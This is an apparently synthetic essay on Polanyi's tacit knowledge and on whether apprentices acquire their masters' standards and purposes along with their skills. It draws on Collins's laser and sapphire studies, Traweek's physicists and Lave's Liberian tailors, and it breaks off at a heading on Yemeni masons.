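# Tacit knowledge and apprenticeship: how norms and purposes travel with transmitted skill

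## Tacit knowledge, and the claim that purposes travel with skill

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words. A baker who can feel that a dough needs a few more minutes has it, and so does a cyclist who stays upright without knowing how. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist turned philosopher, who said that we know more than we can tell. People usually acquire such knowledge through apprenticeship, by working under people who already practise the skill. Apprentices spend years working closely with a master, so they probably learn more than the skill. They might also pick up the trade's sense of good work, its habits, and perhaps even its aims. Whether they do matters to anyone who hopes to pass on values through training, and to anyone who wants a foreign skill without the values of the people who hold it.

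A baker's apprentice at the end of her second year can shape a loaf that rises evenly. This is technique, the ability to produce a result, apart from whether or why she wants it. She can also look at a tray of loaves that any customer would buy and pick out the two that are underproved and should not go on the shelf. She is using the trade's standard, which is what a community counts as good or correct work. If she scolds a newer apprentice for putting those two out, she treats the standard as a norm, a rule about how things ought to be done that people apply to others as well as to themselves. She may or may not have come to care about her master's purpose, such as keeping a slow-fermented rye alive in a town with three supermarkets. A purpose is what the work is for and what the person doing it wants to bring about.

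Technique, standards and purpose are easily separated. A food critic can hold the standard with very little of the technique, and many competent bakers have both but bake to pay the rent. The philosopher Jerry Fodor complained in 1968 that talk of "know-how" confuses doing a thing with doing it well. *Tacit Knowledge*, a guide written at the London School of Economics, reports his remark that competences give rise to verbs and traits to adverbs.

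One real baker's apprentice, Ikuko Tanaka, learned the skill for a purpose of her own, which was to help build a home bread-making machine. The Japanese firm Matsushita, now Panasonic, began work on the machine in 1985 and had trouble with the kneading. Tanaka, who worked on the software, apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel, whose bread had the best reputation in the area. After imitating him and practising, she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers then spent a year on trial and error, which included adding ribs inside the dough case, before a prototype could do the same. The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made the story famous as a case of tacit knowledge captured in a machine and its manual. Ribeiro and Collins (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested that claim by making bread with and without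 a machine and analysing the actions involved each way. The dispute is about how much of the technique went into the device. It does not concern the baker's reasons for baking, which Tanaka did not need in order to learn from him.

### From the clues to the thing

Polanyi based his account on a distinction between two kinds of awareness. In a lecture of the early 1950s, available as the Polanyi Society's *Two Kinds of Awareness* (2024), he described hammering in a nail. The person hammering watches the nail but guides each stroke by the feelings in his palm and fingers, which he does not watch. When the hammer comes down, he feels its head strike the nail, not its handle strike his palm. Polanyi called the awareness of the nail focal and the awareness of the palm subsidiary.

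Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, extended the point from tools to perception and science. We attend *from* clues *to* the thing they jointly mean. We recognise a face among a million from features we could not list. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and they cannot put what they learn to see into words for the next student. We do not experience some clues at all, such as the contractions of the eye muscles that help an object keep its apparent size as it moves.

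So focusing directly on the clues can disrupt a performance. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers may have to stop playing. Polanyi had the same problem when he tried to teach his son to tie a bow tie. He worked out that the task had four steps and showed them one at a time, pausing after each, and after a few rounds he could no longer tie the bow himself. He recovered the ability by making himself forget the steps and think of the bow he wanted. Teachers of a skill often spoil the performance in this way when they spell out its steps.

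The best-known example is Polanyi's cyclist, whose balance can be described by a formula. Let *a* be the bicycle's angle of lean, *v* its speed and *r* the radius of its curve. Gravity tips a leaning bicycle further over. Steering towards the lean puts the bicycle on a curve, and turning with acceleration *v*²/*r* tends to bring it upright. The two effects cancel when *v*²/*r* = *g* tan *a*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For small leans this gives *r* ≈ *v*²/(*g a*), which is Polanyi's rule that the radius should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the imbalance. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 0.1 radians (just under six degrees), the rider needs a radius of about 25 metres, which rises to about 100 metres if she doubles her speed.

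Nobody learns to ride this way. A beginner who stopped to work out the radius would fall before she finished, and she would still have to know what to do with her arms. Polanyi wrote that such knowledge is ineffectual "unless known tacitly". He thought the same of all written instruction. Someone who has memorised a driving manual still has to sit at the wheel, match the words to the pedals and practise until he can drive with little thought of the text. On this view, explicit knowledge is real and useful, but applying it always takes knowledge that is not in the manual.

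Gourlay (2005), in *Tacit knowledge*, objects that Polanyi was wrong about cycling. He cites a 1988 study in which Doyle examined the marks that wet tyres leave on a dry surface. Riders entering a turn quickly first steer briefly *away* from it, although most of them believe they steer straight into it. This evidence concerns how a turn begins, not the rule for recovering from a lean, so it doesn't justify Gourlay's verdict that Polanyi was "completely wrong". His more general objection is stronger. When a writer explains a skill by a tacit rule, there is usually no separate evidence that the performer follows one, so the phrase may only rename what needed explaining. One school of movement research, for instance, explains the switch from walking to running by the body's build and surroundings, without any stored rule. As Gourlay concedes, however, this school lacks a clear theory of learning,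 and race walkers do train themselves not to make the switch.

### The argument from apprenticeship

In the chapter on skills in *Personal Knowledge* (chapter 4), Polanyi (1958) drew a social conclusion from all this. His argument has the following steps.

1. A skilled person follows rules which he does not know as rules, and for some of these nobody can write a prescription.
2. Where there is no prescription, the art can pass only by example, from a master to an apprentice who watches and imitates. The apprentice picks up the rules without noticing, including some that the master does not know he follows.
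3. The apprentice cannot check beforehand that the master's way is right, since the grounds for it are among the things that nobody can state.
4. So the apprentice must trust the master first and understand later, if at all.

Polanyi wrote that "to learn by example is to submit to authority", in a passage that Veritas Journal reprinted as *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*. He also concluded that an art that goes unused for a single generation is lost for good, and that a society that wants to keep such knowledge must submit to tradition. He meant this to apply to laboratories as much as to workshops.

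The guide from LSE separates a weak and a strong reading of "nobody can write a prescription". On the weak reading, people can follow a rule without having stated it, and may do worse once they try to state it. On the strong reading, no one could ever state the rule. Polanyi's wording gives some support to both. He wrote that such rules "can rarely be completely specified", and then only after extensive scientific research, which allows that research may never specify some of them. Fodor rejected the strong reading. He argued that even if a person can't say how to do something, there has to be an answer, and that if a machine could reproduce the performance, its program would be that answer written out.

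Machines now routinely recognise faces, so Polanyi's favourite example is plainly within reach of some mechanisms. But engineers achieved this by training the machines on great numbers of photographs, and nobody can read the resulting numerical settings as a rule for knowing a face. People may also recognise faces differently, just as a mechanical watch and a quartz watch, as the guide points out, keep the same time by different means. The weak reading is enough to explain why an apprentice depends on her master. If nobody in her trade has stated the rule, she needs the master now, whatever researchers may write down later.

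The inference from "nobody can state it" to "it can pass only by example" is weaker, as learning to ride a bicycle shows. Most children learn to balance by wobbling and falling, and watching an expert cyclist for a month would not make them steadier. Polanyi half admitted this in 1966, when he wrote that the pupil has to discover, by an effort of his own, something that the teacher could not tell him. Where learners can see for themselves that they have failed, they could manage without a master, though one saves them time and bruises.

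A cyclist learns from falling that her technique is wrong, but an apprentice has to learn standards from people who already hold them. Only the baker can tell an apprentice that her underproved loaf is unfit to sell, because part of what makes it unfit is that bakers will not sell it. Polanyi's argument therefore works better for standards than for technique, although most of his examples (bicycles, swimming, hammers) are of technique.

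Polanyi himself set limits on the trust in steps 3 and 4, too. Edward Shils, in *On the Tradition of Intellectuals*, returned to Polanyi's 1946 lectures on how scientists train their successors. In those lectures, the pupil submits to his teacher only for a time. As he matures, he relies less on his teacher and more on his own judgement, and the teacher's authority makes itself unnecessary. Gulick, in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, adds a distinction from the same lectures between general authority, which lays down presuppositions, and specific authority, which imposes conclusions. Polanyi wanted general authority for science and thought that specific authority would ruin it.

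This kind of trust can still go to the wrong person. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber (2013) recalls that Robert Millikan, when measuring the charge on the electron, threw out many runs of data without giving substantive reasons. His figure is much closer to the value physicists accept today than it would have been had he kept them, so his judgement of which runs were bad was evidently sound. By contrast, when two chemists announced cold fusion, many laboratories reported that they had reproduced it, and most later withdrew their results. An assistant working with either Millikan or the cold fusion experimenters could not have known at the time whether the judgement he was learning was sound.

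### Understanding a purpose without sharing it

If the argument holds, apprentices pick up unstated rules and the ability to judge work. Polanyi called this ability connoisseurship, and his examples range from wine tasting to medical diagnosis. Shils shows how it is learned in a laboratory, where the student watches how the master chooses problems, selects a technique, reacts to unforeseen difficulties and talks about other people's papers. One of the first things the student learns is carefulness, which Polanyi regarded as routine. What Polanyi called scientific conscience is harder to learn. A scientist needs it to judge how far to rely on other people's data, and no handbook specifies the right degree of caution. Shils concludes that tradition "has a normative content", and on this evidence he is right.

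The apprentice trusts the master's *manner of doing things*, which is trust about means, not final purposes. In his lecture on the hammer, Polanyi said that to see an object as a tool, and not just an oddly shaped thing, a person must know what it is for and "at least hypothetically entertain" that purpose. An apprentice therefore has to understand the purpose of a skill to learn it, but does not have to share that purpose. A burglar who trains under a locksmith has to grasp what locks are for, and he may well come to hold himself to the locksmith's standard of a clean opening, but he does not have to want anybody's house to be secure.

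Polanyi would probably have resisted the comparison for science. He described scientific conscience as the moral element in the foundation of science, and it is hard to see how someone could weigh evidence honestly through years of temptation without wanting to know what is true. Alasdair MacIntyre later made a related case for what he called practices in general. This is a serious reply, but one researcher might weigh evidence scrupulously because she fears for her reputation, and another because she needs a drug to work. At most, standard and purpose are tied together in some fields, and anyone who claims this has to show it for each one.

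### Tacit, or merely unsaid?

The sociologist Harry Collins, who became known for studying physicists as they tried to copy a new laser, thinks the word "tacit" covers too much. In his *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), which Taber reviews at length, he sorts tacit knowledge by why it has not been put into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state with a little more effort but haven't. A master may assume the apprentice already knows it, not realize she needs it, or prefer to keep it to himself. Tanaka's discovery looks like an example, since she could describe the twist in two words once she had seen it. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle or how a dough should feel, stays unstated because of how human bodies and brains work. Collective tacit knowledge is, in Collins's phrase, located in society, and people can acquire it only by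 living among others and keeping up with them. The rules of a language are the standard example. In a bakery, it would include what the town currently accepts as a proper loaf.

Collins objects that much of what earlier writers call tacit is merely unsaid, and that they make a mystery of it. He also objects that Polanyi's stress on the *personal* draws attention to bodies and away from communities, where he thinks the deeper part of the matter lies. Taber accepts only part of Collins's classification. He argues that relational knowledge does not belong in it, because a person who has this knowledge can state it, so it is not tacit for him, and a person who lacks it is simply ignorant. He is also unconvinced that collective knowledge can never be put into words. If people can detect the cues to what suits an occasion, somebody could in principle write those cues down and program a machine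 with them.

Whoever is right about the labels, sorting tacit knowledge into kinds weakens Polanyi's argument in one place and strengthens it in another. The argument fails at its first step for knowledge that is merely unsaid, because a franker master or a better manual could convey it, and the apprentice need not trust anybody uncritically. Bodily skill requires practice, with or without a master. Only collective knowledge requires living for a long time among the people who have it, and most standards belong to this kind. If apprentices ever pick up their masters' aims along with the work, they most likely do so during these long stays. That is a reason to study such stays, but not yet evidence that aims are passed on.

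### Three claims, and the problem of selection

The statement that purposes travel with skill can mean at least three things, and writers slide between them.

- *Standards are part of the skill.* This is close to true by definition. Someone who cannot tell a good loaf from a bad one is not yet a skilled baker, whatever her hands can do.
- *Learners copy incidental habits along with the skill.* An apprentice who does not know which of the master's movements matter has good reason to copy all of them, the twist of the dough and the tap on the side of the bowl alike. Polanyi's demand for imitation that is to some extent uncritical would lead one to expect this. Observers can check it, provided that they know which steps make a difference to the bread.
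- *Learners come to want what their teachers want.* This is the strong claim, and the only one about purposes in the full sense.

People often use evidence for the weaker claims to support the strong one. An apprentice who throws out underproved loaves while the master is in the room shows that she knows the standard, and perhaps that she wants to keep her place. Her later behavior in her own shop, when she could sell a bad batch and nobody would know, is better evidence of what she wants.

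Even that would not show that her training made her want it, because people may choose a training whose aims they already share. Polanyi's own account of science raises this problem of selection. Shils quotes him as saying that authority works between teachers and pupils because both already have a "sufficiently sincere attachment to science", and that nobody can become a scientist without presuming that the doctrine and method of science are fundamentally sound. If this is right, young people who join a laboratory already care about much of what its scientists care about, and finding the same concerns in them ten years later is no evidence that they learned them from the master.

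Selection continues after entry. Suppose 100 people start a baking apprenticeship and 40 of them care about the craft for its own sake. Of those 40, 30 finish. Of the other 60, who find the hours long and the pay poor, only 15 finish. Two-thirds of the 45 who finish care about the craft, compared with two-fifths of those who started, even though nobody's attitude has changed. A visitor who met only those who finished would conclude that the training instils devotion. Masters add to the effect when they pick apprentices who remind them of themselves.

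Researchers can address this difficulty in several ways, though none is easy. They can ask people about their aims before and after the training, and keep in touch with those who drop out. They can also compare trainees with similar people who applied but did not get a place, which helps to separate the effect of the training from the changes most people go through between eighteen and twenty-five. The best evidence comes from cases where an administrative accident assigns people to masters at random. Most studies of apprenticeship use none of these methods, because the researchers were interested in how the work gets done.

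For any case of transmitted skill, then, we can ask what the learner acquired (a technique, a standard, a stray habit or a purpose), how they acquired it (by instruction, imitation, trial and error, or living for a long time among people who took it for granted), and whether they would have had it anyway.

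## Physicists learning to build a laser and to measure a sapphire crystal

Physics laboratories are good places to test Polanyi's claim that skill passes from person to person, because whether a laser works doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of its builder. In the summer of 1971 Harry Collins began visiting British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Almost thirty years later he watched a group in Glasgow try to repeat a measurement that, as far as anyone knew, only a group in Moscow could make. In both cases the learners were working scientists with their own projects who wanted one particular technique from another laboratory.

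### Building a laser from papers and from visits

The TEA laser (transversely excited, atmospheric pressure) is a carbon dioxide laser that runs at ordinary air pressure. In the late 1960s many laboratories were raising the pressure in gas lasers to get more power, but nobody had got much beyond half an atmosphere. At higher pressures an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt, instead of exciting the gas evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem by sending the discharge across the laser's axis instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. It had a working device early in 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

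Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, identified seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He asked at each one who else was working on it, and a questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country turned up no others. He interviewed the physicists and toured their laboratories, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

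Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. He allowed that someone might manage it, if only by reinventing the device. Some of the early papers deliberately left out detail because their authors mainly wanted credit for being first. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. A later article was much fuller, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. One American laboratory decided to follow it, and first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

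The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff. Even so, many of them built what they had seen on a visit and found that it did not work, mainly because the people they had visited did not know which details mattered. One physicist told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. Another, at the Canadian laboratory, was looking at a laser built elsewhere when he realised that its success depended on the inductance of the transformer, which everyone had thought unimportant. He was able to see this only because of his previous experience.

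The electrodes of one model caused the most trouble. The laboratory that supplied the design gave out equations for their curved shape and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of these lasers worked perfectly well. Collins estimated that a conversation between the British laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The laboratory that got stuck had learned a standard from its source that was too strict for the job, and a newcomer had no way of knowing that.

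Not just any contact would do. Every laboratory that passed the technique on had a working laser of its own. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

### What rivals told each other

Nearly everyone told Collins at the start of the interview that their laboratory was open to any visitor. Some admitted to holding things back only after he asked detailed technical questions. Some showed visitors only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question but volunteered nothing, which is an effective way to withhold information because visitors rarely know what to ask. One physicist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

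The university laboratories feared that larger ones would use their ideas to get ahead. Most of the help in Britain came from a government defence laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon, and he thinks it could be generous because it was too far ahead to fear the universities. Eleven of the twelve links through which laboratories learned to build their first lasers rested on some tie besides the laser, such as an earlier exchange of information or a former colleague. One link began because a physicist had been best man at the wedding of somebody in another department of the source laboratory. Collins once deliberately told a laboratory about useful progress at another, and it made no attempt to get in touch.

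He also suspected that etiquette allowed visitors to remember what they saw but not to photograph it. If so, the physicists had norms about sharing information as well as about building lasers. They presumably brought most of these norms with them, since learning to build a carbon dioxide laser wouldn't teach a person to keep quiet in front of a competitor.

### Trusting Moscow before seeing the result

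The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. The time a vibration takes to fall to half its size is about 0.22 times Q divided by the frequency. A crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second with a Q of 4 × 10⁸ takes about 37 minutes, while one with a Q of 5 × 10⁷ takes less than five.

Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, because these ring at an almost pure tone and add less noise at the frequencies where the signal should be. Sapphire looked like the best material. For about twenty years Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat this, but none got above about 5 × 10⁷. Some Western physicists began to doubt the Russian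 figures.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) reports that members of the Glasgow group then spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and that a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow soon afterwards. They did not obtain a high Q value on either visit. But after only a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian results were right, because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked and judged them to be honest.

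The Glasgow group stayed confident in the result despite disappointing measurements that winter. Checkhov had left them a piece of Russian sapphire that was supposed to have a high Q. They worked on it for three weeks and tried twenty different ways of hanging it, but never got above 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him about this, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, such a reply would almost count as disproof. He pressed the group's leader, whom he calls Donald, on why he still believed in the result. Donald answered that when you work with someone for a week, "you either trust them or you don't". He had watched Checkhov make small changes to the apparatus and correctly predict which would improve the reading and which would spoil it.

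Donald had better grounds than this suggests. A Q of 4 × 10⁸ was consistent with the laws of physics, and mistakes in this experiment tend to make the reading too low, because a vibrating crystal can lose energy in many ways but can hardly gain any by accident. But someone could very easily have cheated, for instance by putting a false time scale on the chart. So the Glasgow group mostly had to judge whether the Russians were honest. A week of working side by side is reasonable evidence about that, though a plausible fraud might also have seemed honest.

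This trust determined how long the Glasgow group would keep trying. Collins quotes a physicist who used to build helium-neon lasers with colleagues as saying that, without knowing beforehand that such a laser could work, "you would never believe it". The Glasgow physicists were able to repeat the result because they already trusted it, though scientists usually say that their trust comes from replication.

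Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. He and his hosts worked 90 hours between one Sunday and the next, and he preferred a quick sandwich to going out for a meal. In mid-June they measured a Q of more than 10⁸, which nobody in the West had done before.

### Patience, pork fat and the five kinds of knowledge

The measurement is simple to describe. The physicist hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it and pumps the air out of the chamber. The physicist then sets the crystal ringing with an electric field and records how the ringing dies away. But the thread, the clamp and the remaining air all take energy from the crystal, and each loss lowers the reading, so most of the skill lies in keeping these losses small.

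Donald said that his group learned patience above all. Previously, if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they had been tempted to accept it as the Q of the crystal. Checkhov would keep measuring for days, changing the set-up slightly each time, before he believed such a figure. This patience is a standard for how much work a physicist must put into a measurement before he may believe it.

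Checkhov was also less fussy than his hosts in some ways. They pumped down the chamber for two and a half hours before every run. He halved the time and accepted a poorer vacuum until the final measurement. They had hung the crystal on long threads, like those in a full-sized detector. He used very short ones, which are less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and draw off its energy. These shortcuts left time for more runs. The group thus learned which parts of the work needed care, knowledge that the laboratory with the impossible electrodes had also needed.

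The thread had to be greasy. The Glasgow physicists had used steel piano wire, but Checkhov brought fine Chinese silk, which he greased with pork fat or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that it worked better for some of them than for others. Their laboratory notebook included entries such as a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease".

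Collins uses the case to sort what people can pass on by personal contact into five kinds.

- *Concealed knowledge* is what the host keeps to himself, or what a journal has no space to print. The vacuum used for trial runs may belong here, since nobody would normally report it.
- *Mismatched salience* means that host and visitor pay attention to different things, so the host does not think to mention a detail and the visitor does not think to ask. The length of the thread is a likely example.
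- *Ostensive knowledge* has to be pointed out, shown or felt. A Glasgow physicist could look at the band of grease on a crystal and tell that there was not quite enough, but he had no words for the right amount.
- *Unrecognized knowledge* is something the host does without realising that it matters. The visitor picks up the same habit, and neither of them notices. Collins thinks that some of what Glasgow learned about threads, clamps and grease was of this kind.
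- *Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge* covers abilities such as speaking one's native language correctly, and is close to what Collins later called collective tacit knowledge.

Collins found no sign that anything of the last kind passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared what he calls the language of science. This limits what we can learn about standards from the case. Checkhov changed one part of a code his hosts had held for years, but he did not have to teach them that a low reading needs an explanation or that one does not invent data.

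Some of what he taught could also have been written down. Braginsky and two colleagues had published a book that recommends pork fat and includes a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, although a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. Collins proposes that experimenters report how many months and runs a result took, and how many runs they still need for each new sample. A physicist who read that the first success had taken 165 runs, to use Collins's invented example, would not give up after a morning. He would learn much of the patience the work requires from that number, though not how to adjust a clamp.

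### Secrecy and special crystals

A sceptic could attribute both delays to secrecy rather than tacit knowledge. The laser was a military secret for two years, and after that, rivals held back what they knew. Collins replies that he found no military or industrial secrecy over the design in Britain after the announcement. The Canadians published papers and received visitors from all over the world. Rivalry certainly delayed some laboratories, but it cannot explain the failures that followed visits to people who were hiding nothing and did not themselves know what mattered. Nor does it easily explain the British group that built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up. Collins does not say how much of the delay each cause accounts for, and interviews of this kind could hardly settle it.

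Russian work on sapphire had begun with gyroscopes for guiding cruise missiles, and Western physicists wondered whether the Moscow group had special crystals that nobody else could get. The Russians did nothing to dispel the suspicion. However, during the successful visit of June 1999 the group got a similar value from a piece of American-grown sapphire. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford, again on an American-grown crystal and with no Russian present. Special crystals therefore cannot be the general explanation.

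Crystals do vary, though, and Checkhov's poor sample may well account for some of the winter that the Glasgow group wasted. Checkhov also brought materials, not just know-how, and nobody tested how far the group would have got if it had only been sent silk thread and a frank letter. The visits were probably the quickest way to learn the measurement, but not the only way, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire.

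### Different aims for the same laser

Four of the seven British laser laboratories were working, at least in part, on improving the laser itself. The other three mainly wanted its beam for other experiments, such as damaging surfaces or producing and studying plasmas. All seven needed the same skill and could learn it from people who had it for quite different reasons. Collins reports no laboratory that adopted its source's aims. In the sapphire case the aims were closer. Moscow had measured sapphire as part of a wider programme on materials that lose little energy, while Glasgow wanted mirrors for a detector, but Braginsky was also well known in gravitational-wave research.

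This is fair evidence that technique, and some standards with it, can be passed on without purposes. But it comes from short visits between people who had finished their training and knew what they wanted, and a student who spends years in a laboratory might be affected quite differently. Collins also did not set out to track anyone's aims, so he could have missed a small change in them.

### Learning what to want in particle physics

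The anthropologist Sharon Traweek studied such students and established physicists for her book *Beamtimes and Lifetimes* (1988). She worked mainly at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) in California and at KEK, an accelerator laboratory near Tokyo. Training took about fifteen years. Freie Universität Berlin's *Career Stages and their shifting Challenges*, a lesson plan based on her chapter about careers, divides the path into five stages, from undergraduate to senior statesman, each with its own anxieties and unspoken norms.

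In Traweek's account, as Hein summarises it in *Gender in science*, American undergraduates learn textbook physics as plain fact and are not meant to see it as anyone's interpretation. Graduate students work long hours, do as they are told and hear stories about who succeeded and who failed. The requirements change for postdocs, researchers on short contracts after the doctorate, who have to do the routine work well and also take up something independent and risky. "So far as I know, no one tells this to the postdoc," Traweek wrote, in a passage quoted by Lohwasser (2020) in *Developing Careers in Physics*. Some postdocs sense it at once, some find out when their hard work gets no attention, and others never learn.

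Young physicists also learn what is worth wanting. They come to rank basic research far above applied or secret work, and a post at one of a handful of great laboratories above a post anywhere else. The Los Angeles Times review *‘Beamtimes’ a Look at Little World of Studying Big Ideas* quotes their saying for this: "Knowledge trickles down and students percolate up." And they learn to regard physics as a calling. *More than technical support* (Dana, Pollard and Mueller, 2023) cites a passage from the book in which senior physicists at the laboratory are said to be outraged at the idea of a union, because it implied that people might think of their work there as a mere job.

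This looks much more like the transmission of purposes than anything that happened in Glasgow. But Traweek adds that the physicists had generally been committed to science since early adolescence, so most of them brought the broad purpose with them. Only about a quarter of those who started the training completed it, so the devotion she found among senior people may be due in good part to the less devoted having left. Long-term studies do not necessarily settle this. The sociologist Joseph Hermanowicz writes in Physics World that he followed 55 physicists through their careers, but the youngest group was already 37 on average when he first interviewed them.

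In Lohwasser's survey of a particle physics network, respondents often said that an interest in physics led them to choose the subject, and that their specific interest in particle physics began at university. This suggests that training may narrow a purpose students already have. However, only 23 of about 150 people replied, and they were describing their younger selves from memory.

Traweek's comparison with Japan is better evidence that a community shapes what its members value. The American physicists prized independence and competition, and did not think a majority vote should decide the field's aims. Most of their Japanese colleagues thought it should, and they prized teamwork and the ability to develop younger members. The physicists also had different ideas of a good detector. One American group wanted a machine it could keep adjusting to rule out other explanations of its data. The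 physicists at KEK built theirs for stability, partly because their funders expected it to run for a long time. Both groups were doing high-energy physics, so the physics alone cannot explain these differences. The norms may have come from the laboratories, the funding, or growing up in Japan or California, and the comparison cannot separate the three.

A review in Science Musings (1992) found Traweek at her best on the stages of a career and less convincing on what they mean. Her description of physicists' manner as "competitive, haughty, and superficially nonconformist" also leaves a gap in the evidence, because it covers how they wished to present themselves, and a postdoc who needs a job has good reason to present himself that way whatever he wants. When Lohwasser asked physicists whether they would still like a career in the field, thirteen said yes. One postdoc said no, and explained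 that they looked at their successful colleagues, the full professors and heads of department, and would not like to be in that position in twenty years.

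## Apprentice tailors in Liberia and masons in Yemen

Traweek's physics students had usually wanted to be scientists since early adolescence, so it is hard to tell what their training added. Anthropologists have looked for clearer cases in craft workshops, where they could watch beginners every day and sometimes became apprentices themselves. They report that apprentices learn sewing or bricklaying together with how to treat masters and customers and what sort of person a tailor or mason ought to be.

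The best-known of these workshops were in Tailors' Alley, at the poor edge of the business district in Monrovia, Liberia's capital. The anthropologist Jean Lave did fieldwork there between 1973 and 1978, among 250 Vai and Gola masters and apprentices. In *Teaching, as Learning, in Practice*, Lave (1996) recalls that the tailors mostly made ready-to-wear trousers on foot-treadle sewing machines, a pair or two at a time. They used the profits from one day's sales to buy cloth for the next few pairs.

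### From buttons back to cutting

An apprenticeship in the alley lasted five years on average. Beginners first learned to sew by hand, work the treadle machine and press clothes. The garments that the shops made then served as a curriculum. Apprentices started with hats and drawers for children and moved on to more formal clothes, ending with a suit called the Higher Heights.

A tailor makes trousers by cutting the cloth, sewing the pieces together and then finishing the garment, but apprentices learned these steps in the opposite order. Lave's explanation, reprinted in *Situated Learning* (Lave and Wenger 1991), is that apprentices got to know the general shape of whole garments while sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs. When they went on to sewing, they found out how the pieces fit together, which explained why the master cut them as he did. They therefore knew what each piece was for before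 they began cutting.

Lave adds that this order makes failures rare, especially serious ones. An apprentice can unpick and resew a crooked hem, but he cannot lengthen a trouser leg he has cut too short. In a shop that buys its cloth with the previous day's profits, one bad cut could cost much of a day's earnings.

Each step had two phases. In the first, which Lave calls the "way in", apprentices watched and tried to produce a rough version. In the second, they practised the whole step each time, even if they were already good at parts of it.

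Apprentices also learned about rank from the garments. As they moved from children's drawers to the suit, they learned which clothes went with which people and occasions, and through this the main divisions of their society. They learned how to make a living and why a master deserved respect. The master was above all an example of what they might become. No master could afford to take on two new apprentices at once, so the apprentices in a shop were at different stages. Lave thinks that much of what outsiders would credit to teaching happens between learners who are nearly equals.

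Lave uses *telos*, the Greek word for an end, to mean the direction in which learners change during an apprenticeship. In Tailors' Alley, she writes, the telos was to become a respected tailor among other tailors, and learning to sew was only part of it. She is describing where apprentices ended up, and she expressly distinguishes a telos from a goal that somebody pursues. A boy from a poor family probably wanted an income and some respect before he started learning to sew.

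Lave reports that at least 85 per cent of those who began an apprenticeship finished it and went on working as tailors, a far larger share than among Traweek's physicists. Suppose again that 40 of 100 beginners care about the craft for its own sake. Even if all 15 who leave do not care, the share who care rises only from 40 to 47 per cent. Selection through dropping out therefore cannot explain much of what Lave saw in the masters, though selection at entry still could. The figure is weaker evidence of devotion, because a very poor man who has spent five years learning one trade has good reason to stay in it.

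### Small tasks in real work

Lave and Etienne Wenger used the tailors to develop the idea of legitimate peripheral participation. An apprentice who hems cuffs is *participating*, unlike a pupil who hems a practice cloth, because somebody will buy and wear the trousers. The apprentice's part is *peripheral* because it is small and a mistake in it does little harm. It is *legitimate* because the others in the shop accept that he belongs there and will one day do the rest. On this view, learning is the gradual change from a newcomer's part to a full member's. It takes place within a community of practice, Lave and Wenger's term for a group of people who depend on each other's work over a long period.

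Their other examples include quartermasters in the US Navy, the sailors who plot a ship's position. Novices begin by reading the depth of the water or taking bearings, and pass these figures to more experienced colleagues, whose jobs they later take over. Two quartermaster chiefs told Edwin Hutchins, who studied them, that they preferred recruits with no training because it saved them from having to break habits learned at school.

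Alcoholics Anonymous comes closest to passing on a purpose. At a first meeting, a newcomer may only pick up a white chip, which signals an intention not to drink for 24 hours. He then hears longer-standing members describe their drinking and recovery, and starts to tell his own story. They seldom correct him, but they take up the parts that fit the group's view of alcoholism and ignore the rest. Eventually he visits other drinkers to persuade them to join. By then he has learned to see his past differently and is working for the organisation's aim, but he may well have come because he already wanted to stop drinking. Cain, whose study Lave and Wenger quote, found that most people *who remain* learn to tell a story that fits the group's view.

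Lave goes further, arguing from cases like these that people in a workshop are mainly becoming certain kinds of persons, and that who they are becoming shapes what they know. If so, it would be a mistake to treat the tailor's technique and his respect for his master as two separate things he acquired. But people do sometimes acquire one without the other, as Tanaka did in the hotel bakery. Trevor Marchand, an architect turned anthropologist, learned to build minarets so that he could write about how builders learn.

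### Thirteen months on the minarets

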